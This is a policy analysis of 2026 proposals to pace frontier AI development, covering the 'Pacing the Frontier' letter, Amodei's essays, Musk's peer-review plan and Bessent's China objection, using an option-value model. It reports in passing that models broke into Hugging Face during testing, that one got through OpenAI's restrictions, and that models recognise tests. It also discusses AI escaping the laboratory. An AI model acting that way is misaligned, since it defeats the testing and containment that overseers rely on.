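On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, found Musk's SpaceX conspicuously absent.

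The request is almost a textbook case of asking for option value. In the example, being able to wait raises the value of the decision from 45 to 85.5. If the tools cost 2 to build and there were only a one in five chance that anyone would need them, their expected value would still be about 8 before subtracting that cost.

Nate Soares complained that the signatories had played down the danger. If engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the uses the signatories suggest for the extra time, would restrain a superintelligence. The last criticism is the most important, because extra time helps only if people can use it. But Soares wants AI development to stop, and governments would need much the same tools to stop it as to slow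 it down.

An option also has no value if nobody would ever use it. The signatories don't say what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Every lab could sincerely support the statement and still conclude each time that it was too early to slow down.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei went further and proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators straight away. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

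Evaluators who can see what companies are doing would help solve the problem of trust, because a company is more likely to wait if it can confirm that its rivals are waiting. But evaluators could not stop a company that decided going ahead was worth getting caught.

Amodei also addressed what people would learn from a delay, which the example depends on. He thinks the pause that Musk supported in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time had little ability to deceive anyone or act for themselves. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

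He is probably right that researchers can learn much more now than in 2023, but the evidence that they would learn enough is mixed. According to Axios, Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Models that recognise tests also make a year of testing less informative. But in the example, a year's delay needs only about a one in five chance of exposing an unsafe system to be justified. Delay can also help if researchers use it to repair systems as well as inspect them.

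In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the chance of disaster depends on how people build it. This is also a fair criticism of the example, which fixes the risk at 5 percent. But it applies equally to racing, since a company that hurries may raise the risk from 5 percent to 10.

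### Musk's plan for rivals to test each other

Musk suggested a lighter alternative in a July interview with The Economist. The leading companies would talk every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two with each new model before release. Government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that its rivals had found. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that Musk prefers this because officials without deep technical knowledge can't easily judge whether a model is fit to release. In 2017, by contrast, he had wanted regulators to make every company pause. According to 澎湃新闻, he said in September that Chinese companies should join the peer review too, so that no company would be judging its own models.

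The plan's main attraction is that it loses little time. If the loss from a year's delay is 10, the loss from two weeks is about 0.4, and a check that brief would be worth having even if it caught only 1 unsafe system in 100. Rivals also have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But they have a motive to exaggerate too, because delaying a competitor's model helps their own business, so the plan needs someone neutral to settle disputes. Musk's company was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which several of the other companies already share information about threats.

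A more serious weakness is the timing of the tests. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, and the model that got through OpenAI's restrictions in September was still in training, so a review just before release would have come too late for both. Musk has also said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release is valuable for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is out, but it protects much less against a system that could escape from the laboratory or is already designing its successor there.

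### The stop button

Musk thought people perhaps shouldn't press a stop button because abundance was the most likely outcome. But the most likely outcome is a poor guide when the unlikely one is permanent. In the example, launching has a 95 percent chance of a good result, yet it is still the wrong choice when waiting a year would show whether the result would be good.

Musk's remark can be defended if stopping means stopping for ever, because the choice is then between the gamble and nothing. At a 10 percent risk, the gamble is worth taking if ruin is less than nine times as bad as abundance is good. At 20 percent, the limit is four times. Someone who cares only about people alive today might accept those terms, and Jones's model shows how. Someone who counts future generations would not, because extinction would take everything from them, while abundance could still come later.

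But a button that stops AI could stop it temporarily. People could press it, learn what they could and start again, so it would give them the option to wait. Musk gave no reason for refusing a temporary stop. IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, includes more of his reply about boarding a rocket with the same odds. He said that if nobody can prevent the risk, people can only make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible. A temporary stop would be one way to do that, if it were available.

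### "The Chinese won't pause"

"We can't pause," US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay appeared, and that Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

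Bessent's conclusion follows if a Chinese lead would be about as bad as an unsafe AI. With R at −1,000, waiting makes sense only if the chance that China launches in the meantime is below about 4 percent. His critics have to dispute how bad he thinks a Chinese lead would be or how likely he thinks it is. They could say that Chinese control of AI would be bad but recoverable, while extinction would be permanent, or that an American superintelligence that nobody can control would not be a victory for America. Bessent also assumes that racing keeps China behind.

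The chance that China launches first depends partly on how long the wait lasts. If American companies are six months ahead, a three-month delay does them little harm, but a year's delay could lose them the lead. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would give American companies more room to slow down, but they may also make Beijing less willing to sign an agreement.

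The US government has already shown that it can impose short delays. Over the summer the administration made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI postpone the full release of another, as Nolan reports. These orders delayed products, but research continued. At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards but does not commit the companies to slowing down.

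An agreement with China would affect this calculation more than anything the companies can do alone. If inspections cut the chance of a rival launch from a half to a tenth, waiting would be the better choice unless R were below about −320, which corresponds to a 38 percent chance that the rival system is unsafe. Musk thinks China might agree to mutual testing, according to TRT Haber. In September the White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can't show either government that the other has stopped, but each could learn from it of an accident in the other's laboratories while there was still time to respond.
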